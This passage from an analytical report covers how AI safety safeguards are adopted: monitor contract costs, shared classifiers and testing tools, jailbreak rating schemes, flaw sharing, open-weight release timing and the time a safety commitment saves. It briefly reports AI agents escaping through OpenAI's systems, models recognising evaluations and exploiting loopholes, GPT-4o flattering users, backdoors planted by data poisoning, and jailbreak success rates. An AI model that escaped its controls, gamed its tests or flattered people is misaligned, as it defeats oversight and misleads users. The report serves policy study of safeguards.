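The developer may prefer that no monitor passes, since it then has nothing to install. If no one else could submit monitors, the developer could submit none. It might also report that a rival's monitor slows its systems by 8%, so the tester has to measure the overhead itself.

Some of the gaming would happen before the contract is signed. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for a specification that their own product meets and their rivals' products don't. A developer could also ask for a pass mark of 99.9%, which might look responsible while ensuring that the countdown to the deadline never starts.

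#### The weakness of buyers

Suppose that a buyer pays $100 million a year and that serving it takes $40 million of computing. If the clause covered only the buyer's own work, a monitor with an overhead of 5% would cost the developer

5% × $40 million = $2 million a year

Receiving half price would cost the developer $50 million, so it would install the monitor. But item 3 also covers the developer's own tests, where the Hugging Face break-in began. If those tests use $2 billion of computing, monitoring them costs another $100 million a year, and the developer would do better to accept half price. Even losing the customer would cost the developer only about $60 million, because it would no longer have to serve that customer. A single buyer of this size can therefore protect its own work but can't change how the developer does research. At least three such buyers would have to act together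 for the developer to lose more from half price than it would spend on monitoring.

Vaccine buyers solved a similar problem by acting together, with Gavi negotiating on behalf of 73 countries. The GSA also buys for many agencies, yet it changed its clause considerably after industry objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major complaints. Between March and October, the GSA narrowed the range of contracts the clause covers and capped the contractor's liability. Some of the changes clarified the clause, but they also suggest that sellers could bargain hard over a requirement to install an expensive monitor.

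Large buyers may also want fewer safeguards. The GSA's March draft said a model "must not refuse" work based on the contractor's discretionary policies, which might have ruled out some filters. At about the same time, the Pentagon reportedly demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Insurers would support safeguards more reliably, because weaker safeguards mean more claims, but only if their policies covered the developers and the disasters in question.

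## Shared tools that make safeguards cheaper to adopt

In the sample contract, a monitor with an overhead of 5% would add $100 million a year to the developer's research costs, so the developer would rather lose half of a $100 million payment than install it. If the overhead were 0.5%, the monitor would add about $10 million, and the developer would install it under the same contract. Making a safeguard cheaper can therefore help a commitment as much as increasing the penalty. Companies, governments and charities already give away some of what developers need, including finished classifiers, testing software and lists of known jailbreaks.

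### What adoption costs

Sharing lowers some parts of the cost much more than others.

| Part of the cost | What the company pays for | What sharing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding a method that works | Remove most of it, once somebody publishes the method |
| Data | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests | Remove much of it, though the most dangerous examples can pass only between trusted companies |
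| Engineering | Fitting the safeguard into products, hosting platforms and internal systems | Help a little, through common interfaces |
| Testing | Software, expert attackers and time | Supply the software and known attacks; each system still needs its own test |
| Running cost | Computing power, and customers annoyed by false alarms | Help only indirectly, through more efficient methods |
| Upkeep | Repairs after new jailbreaks, new models and product changes | Spread news of attacks; each company still has to install the repair |

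Let S be the part of the cost that one party can pay on everybody's behalf, and P the part that each company has to pay itself. For n companies:

total cost without sharing = n × (S + P)

total cost with sharing = S + n × P

Suppose a safeguard involves $10 million in costs that companies can share and $5 million that each company must pay itself. If six companies adopt it, sharing cuts their total cost from $90 million to $40 million. But even a company that gets the shared part free still pays its own costs, which can be the larger part for a large developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches the company used up to 16% of all its computing power on models that check content for safety. OpenAI's later monitoring of agents needed about 20%.

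Published research can also lower P. Anthropic has published a method of reading a model's internal activity that helped cut the overhead of Anthropic's filters to under 1%. OpenAI mentions in its account of Astra's release that it added classifiers of this general kind to its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have developed them independently, but a company starting now at least knows that the approach works.

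### Open classifiers

Meta released Llama Guard, a free classifier for chatbots, in December 2023. Given a list of forbidden categories, it labels a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe and names any category violated. Meta pays for the development, and whoever runs the filter pays for the computing. Meta trained the first version on about 14,000 examples. On a public test set from OpenAI, that version scored 0.847 for average precision, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own moderation service. By April 2025 Meta had released a fourth version, which can also check images.

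OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reduces the work of setting up and updating a content classifier. To train an ordinary classifier, staff have to collect and label thousands of examples, and they must retrain it whenever the rules change. A company using gpt-oss-safeguard gives the model a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, so the company can change the rules by editing the policy.

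OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the two sizes of the model with OpenAI's internal tool, on which it is based, and with general-purpose models. The measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags.

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
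|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, large | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, small | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal tool | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, large, without the safety training | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss, small, without the safety training | 78.7% | 75.9% |

So a company can download a small model that does nearly as well on these tests as the tool OpenAI uses internally. But both tests mainly cover ordinary abuse, such as harassment and sexual content. They don't measure how well a filter resists an expert who spends a week trying to get help with a pathogen.

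OpenAI also acknowledges that its model can be slow and compute-intensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The model therefore saves on data and upkeep but costs more to run. Other companies can limit this expense by copying the two-stage arrangement OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent.

ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free online safety tools, spent months helping OpenAI test the model and write instructions for it. Discord and the safety company SafetyKit also tested it early. ROOST started in February 2025 with $27 million from technology companies and foundations for its first four years. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, shows how engineers can run the model through an interface that returns verdicts in a standard format, which should make it easier to swap filters.

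The number of products that run either classifier is unknown. ROOST reports 90.5 million downloads a month for an open classifier that detects sexual images, which suggests strong demand for free filters. But automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller.

These tools probably help small companies most, because frontier developers have the staff and data to build their own classifiers. Frontier developers also don't share all their safeguards. For example, OpenAI has published sample policies through ROOST for protecting teenagers, but says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards.

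### Shared tests

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, publicly funded program for testing models, in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect handles the rest, such as connecting to different companies' models, running code in a sandbox and recording what happened. METR has moved its testing to Inspect. One organisation can run a test that another wrote for Inspect without rebuilding it, which makes results easier to check.

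Anthropic released Petri, which is built on Inspect, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a model discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model then plays the users and tools, and another reads the conversation and scores the tested model for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 such descriptions. The UK institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri can reduce weeks of work to hours, but the scoring model makes mistakes, and the tested model may detect that the situation is artificial.

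Other organisations test safeguards and publish the results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For help with chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent and nobody banned the attacker, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

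GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%

Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − (1 − 0.057)^10 ≈ 44%

Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes results harder for outsiders to check, but a published test would soon lose its value. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, instead publishes a method for testing jailbreaks that consist of a single prompt. The method is meant to make results reproducible, since developers have usually tested in their own ways.

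Shared tests are especially useful for commitments because they provide a pass mark that the company didn't set itself. Programs and benchmarks don't replace the biologists and hackers who look for attacks nobody has thought of, and these experts' time is one of the larger costs of testing.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading developers founded in July 2023, partly to share information about risks. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its director's testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum receives industry funding and has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

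The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum launched. They had spent about a year with their lawyers and experts defining what it would cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that companies may share under the agreement: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve a filter or look for the same flaw in their own systems.

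The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not published how many flaws were shared or repaired, or how quickly the repairs followed. Its claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a company that gets a copy can test its own filters the same day. Without dates, though, nobody outside the Forum can calculate how much the agreement has shortened any delay in repairs.

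Flaws found by outsiders often aren't reported to every company they affect. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that many researchers either tell only one developer about the flaws they find or, partly for fear of legal trouble, don't report them. They propose a centre that would pass a standard report to every affected company. More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, so some of the delay is the time it takes companies to hear about it.

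#### A common jailbreak rating

Companies that receive hundreds of reports of flaws need to know which flaws to fix first. For ordinary software, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published a draft of a similar system for jailbreaks in cybersecurity when it put Claude Fable 5 back on sale in 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's drafting partners.

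The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily attackers can find it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A company may raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise lower the level to postpone a repair.

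OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating for jailbreaks. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed one. If companies agree on a scale, they could promise to fix every jailbreak at level 3 or above within, say, seven days. Outsiders could then compare the companies' records.

Anthropic's draft has a weakness as a trigger, however, because it scores the first question relative to whatever else is available at the time. A jailbreak that lets a model find a famous software flaw would have scored highly in 2021, when no other tool could find it, but scores zero now that every scanner can. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a commitment tied to the rating would weaken if a careless competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards. The score for jailbreaking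 a well-protected model could then fall to zero just as the risk to the public grew. The clauses about competitors in some safety frameworks have a similar problem.

### What each company still has to build

A probe like Anthropic's works only on the model it was trained for. Two models represent the same idea with different internal numbers, so a probe trained on Claude would produce nonsense on Gemini. Google could use Anthropic's method, and even its training examples, but would have to fit the probe to Gemini and refit it for each new model. Probes are therefore the hardest filters to share as finished products, although they need the least computing to run. An open classifier that reads only text works with any model but needs more computing.

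Security against theft and escape depends even more on the individual company. Developers can agree on a list of controls, but each company has to find out which of its staff can copy the weights, which old servers still have access and whether its sandbox is sealed. OpenAI's agents escaped through OpenAI's own systems, and the company could not have learned from an outside tool how those systems fitted together.

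Some information is also too dangerous to publish. A collection of working jailbreaks helps attackers as much as defenders, and a good test for biological misuse contains the questions a weapon-maker would ask. The Forum plans to share some tools privately with the organisations that need them. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review the Forum's publications on cyberattacks before release. These precautions are hard to avoid, but small developers outside the trusted group get the least help, even though they often have the least expertise.

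### Matching images of child abuse

Online platforms have shared one safeguard, PhotoDNA, for much longer. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed it in 2009 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. The program converts a picture to greyscale, resizes it, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. This produces a string of numbers, or digital fingerprint, that stays almost the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. A platform compares the fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints of known images, so it doesn't have to store the known images.

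Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and lets qualifying organisations use it free. Sharing the tool removed nearly all the cost of research, and NCMEC and similar groups supply the data. Even with a free and proven tool, Facebook took two years to adopt it, in 2011, and Twitter took four, in 2013.

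NCMEC received about 1.1 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. PhotoDNA doesn't account for all of the increase, because the reports come from several kinds of detection and also reflect the growth of the platforms. In 2024 the number fell to 20.5 million, partly because NCMEC began letting companies combine related reports and partly, NCMEC thinks, because more messages were encrypted. More than 1,600 companies had registered to report to NCMEC by 2023, but only 245 sent any reports that year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but probably not all of the nearly 1,400.

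American law requires platforms to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. Adoption has been uneven, roughly as one would expect for a free tool without a commitment to use it. Most of the biggest platforms adopted it under strong public pressure, with almost nobody defending the material. Many smaller ones apparently did not, and after privacy objections Apple abandoned a plan to check photos as users uploaded them to its cloud service.

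A shared list of AI jailbreaks goes out of date much faster than a list of fingerprints for known images, because an attacker can reword a jailbreak until the filter no longer recognises it. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues also cite some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. If so, upkeep will take a growing share of the budget, and it is one of the costs that sharing reduces least.

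### Objections to sharing

Developers may free ride, each waiting for others to pay for the research and data, so that nobody does enough. This matters less for safeguards than for most products, because Anthropic benefits when a competitor copies its filter and a disaster becomes less likely. Maintenance is a bigger problem, because companies get good publicity when they release a tool and much less when they repair it three years later. ROOST's initial funding covers only four years, and a safeguard that thousands of small companies depend on could decay once its sponsor loses interest.

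A flaw in a shared tool can also affect everyone who uses it. Anyone can download an open classifier, test prompts against it in private until one gets through, then use that prompt on every product that relies on the classifier. Poisoned training data could have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues report research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave when it received a particular phrase. Researchers found a similar weakness in fingerprinting in 2021, when they extracted an early version of Apple's matching program and within days produced two different images with the same fingerprint.

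Companies should combine the shared tool with other protections. A company can put an open classifier in front of a model trained to refuse, add its own examples to the training data, and review suspicious accounts afterwards. For a small company that would otherwise have no filter, even one with known weaknesses is an improvement. Frontier developers mostly don't rely on the same filter, and they would have less excuse for doing so.

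Competition law is a more practical obstacle, because it can restrict sharing commercially sensitive information as well as agreeing on limits. The Forum restricts what members can share and how they can use it partly for this reason. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export rules allow. Sharing a list of jailbreaks is probably easy to defend, since it improves everyone's product and leaves each company free to decide what to sell. A standard that every developer must meet is riskier, because large companies could write it to suit themselves.

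Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and can reject its rules. Without similar oversight, the new body would have trouble showing smaller developers that its standards were about safety.

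Finally, a shared tool makes it easier to adopt a safeguard in name only. A developer could install a free classifier, set its threshold so high that it hardly ever blocks anything, and truthfully announce that it filters all its traffic. The carmakers' pledge avoided this by defining how much a braking system had to slow the car. An AI pledge would need a similar definition, and independent tests like Gray Swan's could provide one.

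### Whether sharing can replace commitments

In the two-company example, each developer paid 4 for a filter and the pledge held only if checks caught more than 60% of cheating. Suppose that sharing pays for half of the filter, so that it costs 2. A company that keeps the pledge now gets

3 + 3 − 2 = 4

A company that cheats without getting caught still gets 5. The pledge holds if 4 is more than (1 − p) × 5, so the checks only need to catch slightly more than 20% of cheating.

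Sharing can replace a commitment only if it lowers a safeguard's cost so far (below 1 in the example) that a company gains by using the safeguard anyway. This could happen with some text filters and with testing software, which nobody had to promise to adopt. For more expensive safeguards, sharing makes a commitment easier to keep and to enforce, but a company still has a reason not to use them.

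Test results from 2026 suggest that many safeguards against misuse are still in the second group. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be defeated for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already used.

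xAI does not belong to the Forum, but Google helped found it and had been part of the sharing agreement for more than a year. Google also had plenty of money and engineers, so neither ignorance nor poverty explains the gap. It may have been a matter of timing, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was an older model than Fable 5. Google had also found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach its alert threshold, so its framework may not have required anything stronger. In that case the missing piece was a commitment that applied to the model, and more sharing would not have supplied it.

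All six Forum members also have safety frameworks, so they already combine sharing with commitments. They could connect the two more closely by using FAR.AI's minimum standard as an availability trigger. Once a defence enters the standard, each member would have six months to adopt an equivalent.

Commitments can also lead companies to develop tools worth sharing. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's filters came about this way, because of its ASL-3 rule. Without such a commitment, a company might have done the same research later or kept it to itself.

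## Which delays the commitments shortened and which they did not

Anthropic promised to build strong filters against biological misuse and, eventually, to protect its model weights from governments. It delivered the filters but dropped the promise on weights. The delays had different causes. Finishing the filters mainly required getting many departments to do hard but possible work, while nobody knew how to keep a government out without stopping nearly all of the company's other work.

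### The nine cases compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that a promise saved time, whatever the quality of the safeguard.

| Case | Trigger | Who judges it | Penalty | Time to adoption | Evidence of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology filters | Capability, with a buffer | Anthropic | Delay of its own model | 20 months after the rule, 108 days after the research results | Moderate: insiders' accounts and older plans |
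| Biology safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Capability, with a buffer | Each company | Delay of its own model | Ready at launch; lag unknown | Weak: shared test results explain the timing better |
| Anthropic's promises on weights and pausing | Capability | Anthropic | Halt to training and release | Theft protection on time under an amended standard; pause removed after 29 months | Some for security hiring, none for the higher levels |
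| OpenAI's Astra | Capability, with a buffer | OpenAI | Halt to development | 27 days from finding to release | Moderate for the product, weak for research, where a break-in came first |
| Laws in Europe and California | Risk tiers and "state of the art" in Europe, the company's own framework in California | The company, then officials | Fines | Not established | Too early to tell |
| Joint pledges, especially Seoul | Date for publishing a framework | Anyone | None | At least ten of twenty signatories by the deadline, about nine months after the summit | Fairly strong for documents, none for safeguards |
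| Carmakers' braking pledge | Date | Carmakers report, and anyone can test a car | None, but the regulator could write a rule | Up to seven and a half years | Fairly strong for the slowest makers |
| Vaccine contract, beside AI contracts | Availability of a vaccine that met set criteria | The scheme's supervisors | No subsidy | First use in 2010, the year after the launch | Fairly strong for supply, very weak for invention; no comparable AI contract known |
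| Shared tools | Mostly none | Each user | None | Repair times unknown | Weak: companies adopt the cheapest tools without a promise |

Some of the best evidence comes from the carmakers and the vaccine, partly because those cases are easier to study. Economists could compare one vaccine with another, and the regulator published yearly figures for every carmaker. An AI company's commitment may have worked just as well, even if no such figures exist to show it.

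Heavier penalties were not associated with faster adoption. One Anthropic commitment carried the heaviest penalty in the table, a halt to training, but the company removed the commitment before judging that any model had triggered it. The braking pledge had no penalty, yet four carmakers fitted the brakes to about another quarter of their vehicles in the final year. Nine cases this different can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a company's ability to do what it promised and outsiders' ability to check matter more than the size of the penalty.

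### Indecision, poor coordination and late starts

An if-then commitment reduces indecision because people settle the question before a launch is at stake. Anthropic decided to protect its next top model before it had that model's test results, and OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after forming it. This works only if the wording is clear. In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and a watchdog read the same passage differently, and they argued about it after the release.

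The first reason Anthropic gives for publishing a safety roadmap is coordination, since many of the goals need people from different departments who report to different managers. But in May 2026 the company decided against a dated public goal for its project on how long to keep customers' data, because it thought its internal processes would move the work along well enough. If so, an internal deadline can sometimes have the same effect. A public promise probably helps most when no powerful manager supports the safeguard.

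Starting earlier can save the most time, because a company can do months of work before anyone is exposed to the danger. Anthropic published its plan for filters seven months before it activated them. OpenAI had not promised to run its monitor on every test, and it extended the monitor's coverage only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Delay caused by competitors

A company may know exactly what to do and still wait because it fears losing customers. If no other company has made the same commitment, that fear remains and gives the company a reason to drop its own. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

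They also describe a commitment in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy that works in the other direction. Anthropic will match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective and Anthropic can adopt it at a similar cost. This is close to an availability trigger, since a better safeguard at another company sets it off. Its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as more effective or similar in cost, and on how soon Anthropic has to act. It could help spread the best existing safeguard, but it has no effect while every company waits for another to go first.

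Commitments also bind competitors only if outsiders can compare the companies' rules. Anterola and colleagues warn that companies' danger thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. A company can therefore justify a quick release while claiming to keep much the same promises as everyone else. In the two-company example, the pledge held because both companies had promised the same filter.

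### A missing technique

A commitment can get people working on a research problem without guaranteeing that they will solve it. Anthropic met its goal of outdoing its bug bounty, but it already had a technical approach in mind when it started.

Anthropic's work on isolated networks went less well. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of its roadmap, shows that on 2 April 2026 it promised an inventory of what such networks would need. By 5 May, after early discussions, it doubted they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The goal may have helped the company find this out sooner, but it did not produce a secure network.

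Another missing technique is a way to give models with public weights safeguards that survive further training meant to remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls several methods conceptually promising but says nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models. If a developer promised today to publish only models with lasting safeguards, the promise could keep dangerous weights private, but the safeguards might still take years to develop.

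### An uncertain test

Commitments can't make an ambiguous test clear, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The problem may be getting worse, because models increasingly recognise evaluations and exploit loopholes in them, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A company can decide in advance how to act when test results are unclear, as the companies with a buffer did. This saves waiting for a better test, provided that the safeguard is a small enough burden to use even when it may not be needed.

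### Weights that are already public

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, whatever it later promises. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on computers the company controlled. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

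Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how little time there may be to act:

- On 16 July 2026 Moonshot began offering the model as a service.
- On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment.
- On 27 July Moonshot published the weights.

The assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. The model was well behind the leaders, gaining full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. It did complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The release may therefore have added little danger. But if the testers had found something much worse, Moonshot would have had only four days to change its plans.

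*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, contrasts Moonshot's Kimi K3, which people can download, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model to which the company can withdraw access. Moonshot can still improve its own service and publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but people who downloaded the original can ignore both. The new safeguard never comes into use on their copies, so the exposed period for those copies has no end date.

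A commitment for open models therefore has to take effect before publication. For example, a developer could commit to offering a model only through its own service for 90 days, and to publishing the weights only after outsiders have tried to remove the safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* estimates that a competent team could find out within a few weeks whether the safeguards on the newest large models withstand such attempts, but says that no major laboratory publishing open weights has done so. This part of the delay comes from indecision, so a commitment could shorten it.

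Some safeguards have to start before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that the model would learn less that an attacker could recover. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. They add that another team found a version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss.

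### A timeline in months

An invented example shows how the cause of a delay affects what a promise can save. Suppose that a company needs these times to put a new filter into use:

| Step | Without a promise | With a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 4 months | 1 month |
| Engineering | 5 months | 5 months |
| Product integration | 4 months | 2 months |
| Testing | 3 months | 2 months |
| Total | 16 months | 10 months |

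The commitment does not shorten engineering, because the engineers have the same problem to solve. It shortens decision-making, because the company has already settled most of the question. It also shortens integration, because other departments expect the filter, and testing, because the company has set a pass mark.

Researchers publish the method in month 2. The company sees the first signs of danger in month 12 and releases the risky model in month 14. Without a promise, it starts work when it sees those signs:

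filter in use = 12 + 16 = month 28

exposed period = 28 − 14 = 14 months

With a promise, the company starts as soon as the method exists:

filter in use = 2 + 10 = month 12

The filter is ready two months before the model, so there is no exposed period. The company finishes 16 months sooner, and 10 of those months come from the earlier start.

Now suppose that the method appears only in month 20. The company without a promise has finished deciding by month 16 and then has to wait. The company with a promise also decided long ago, but it can't build the filter any earlier:

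without a promise = 20 + 5 + 4 + 3 = month 32

with a promise = 20 + 5 + 2 + 2 = month 29

The promise now shortens the delay by three months, but the public is still exposed for 15 months. The company could avoid the exposure by holding back the model until month 29, but it would then lose 15 months of sales. When the method came early, a promise to hold back the model would have cost the company nothing. Anthropic had promised to delay models. It kept that promise when the filters were ready in time, and removed it when the next safeguards looked years away.

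The trigger can also come too late. Suppose that the method is ready in month 2, as before, but the tests miss the danger until month 18, four months after the release. If the company waits for the trigger before it starts, then

with a promise = 18 + 10 = month 28

without a promise = 18 + 16 = month 34

| Situation | In use without a promise | In use with a promise | Exposed period with a promise |
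|---|---|---|---|
| Early method, early start | Month 28 | Month 12 | None |
| Late method | Month 32 | Month 29 | 15 months |
| Early method, late trigger | Month 34 | Month 28 | 14 months |

With the late trigger, the company can follow its rule exactly and still leave people exposed for 14 months. A company that had made no promise but noticed the danger in month 12 would finish at the same time. A promise to start work when the method became available would have avoided the problem, because the company could have finished in month 12 without first having to recognise the danger. If the company had published the weights in month 14, even a filter finished in month 15 would have come too late for copies already downloaded.

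The time saved depends on the numbers chosen. A well-run company with firm internal deadlines might need only ten months without any public promise, and a badly run one might miss its promised date. The ranking of the results is more reliable than their size, because engineers can't build a filter until somebody has worked out how, however well the company is managed.

### Naming a technique, a result or a date

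When a commitment names a technique, engineers know what to build, but the technique may turn out to be the wrong one. In April 2026 Anthropic set a goal for "provable inference", a way to show that a particular set of weights had produced an output. By October the company preferred the term "inference verification", because the original name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. Anthropic could revise the goal freely because it had written the goal itself. A contract or law that named the narrower method might have bound the company to it. A company can also have the right technique but not use it everywhere, as happened when Anthropic's filters were off for contractors.

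If a company promises a result, it can choose the best method, but somebody has to decide whether it has achieved the result. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI's framework, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider can't measure either of these. The carmakers chose a result that anyone could measure, a 10 mph drop in speed, and all of them achieved it, but that drop was too small to ensure good braking at ordinary road speeds.

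Deadlines are the easiest commitments to check, but often also the easiest to keep with little effect. Anthropic's goal on customer data required a report by 1 April 2026 and, within six weeks of the report's completion, either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. The company met both deadlines and announced that it would set no new goal. It also said that a major project to improve its practices was under way, but the goal hadn't required one. A goal for January 2027 similarly lets Anthropic publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

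Companies can also move a commitment's deadline. Anthropic postponed its inventory for isolated networks ten days before it was due. The Seoul deadline stayed fixed and prompted companies to publish a group of frameworks, some of which committed them to very little.

The carmakers' commitment avoided some of these failures by combining a measurable result, a fixed date and a stated share of vehicles, while letting each maker choose between radar, cameras and lasers. AI companies could do the same by promising to reach a given catch rate by a deadline across a stated share of traffic, though they would still be tempted to agree on a target they could already meet.

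### What a promised safeguard can displace

A deadline can speed up one safeguard by taking people away from another. Suppose that a company has ten engineers, who can finish either of two safeguards in four months. The company has promised a filter that would prevent 1 unit of harm a month. It could also fix its general security, which would prevent 2 units a month, but nobody outside is waiting for that. Without the promise, it would fix the security first. Because of the promise, it builds the filter first:

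gain from the earlier filter = 4 × 1 = 4

loss from the later security work = 4 × 2 = 8

The public record would show that a filter was finished four months sooner, even though people were less safe overall. Outsiders would probably count the commitment as a success, because the security work had no published deadline.

Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic neglected small security repairs is about this kind of displacement. OpenAI's response to Astra may have had a similar effect. Some research had to wait for engineers to move it to safer systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the new rules had interrupted some of that work too.

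A flexible goal can limit the damage from a poorly chosen project, as when Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks in favour of general security repairs. A company with a strict deadline would have had to break its promise or continue with a project it had begun to doubt. But the more easily a company can postpone a goal, the less the goal does to prevent delay. One compromise would be to keep the deadline strict but let the company postpone a promised safeguard only if it names the safety work that will take its place and sets a date for that work.
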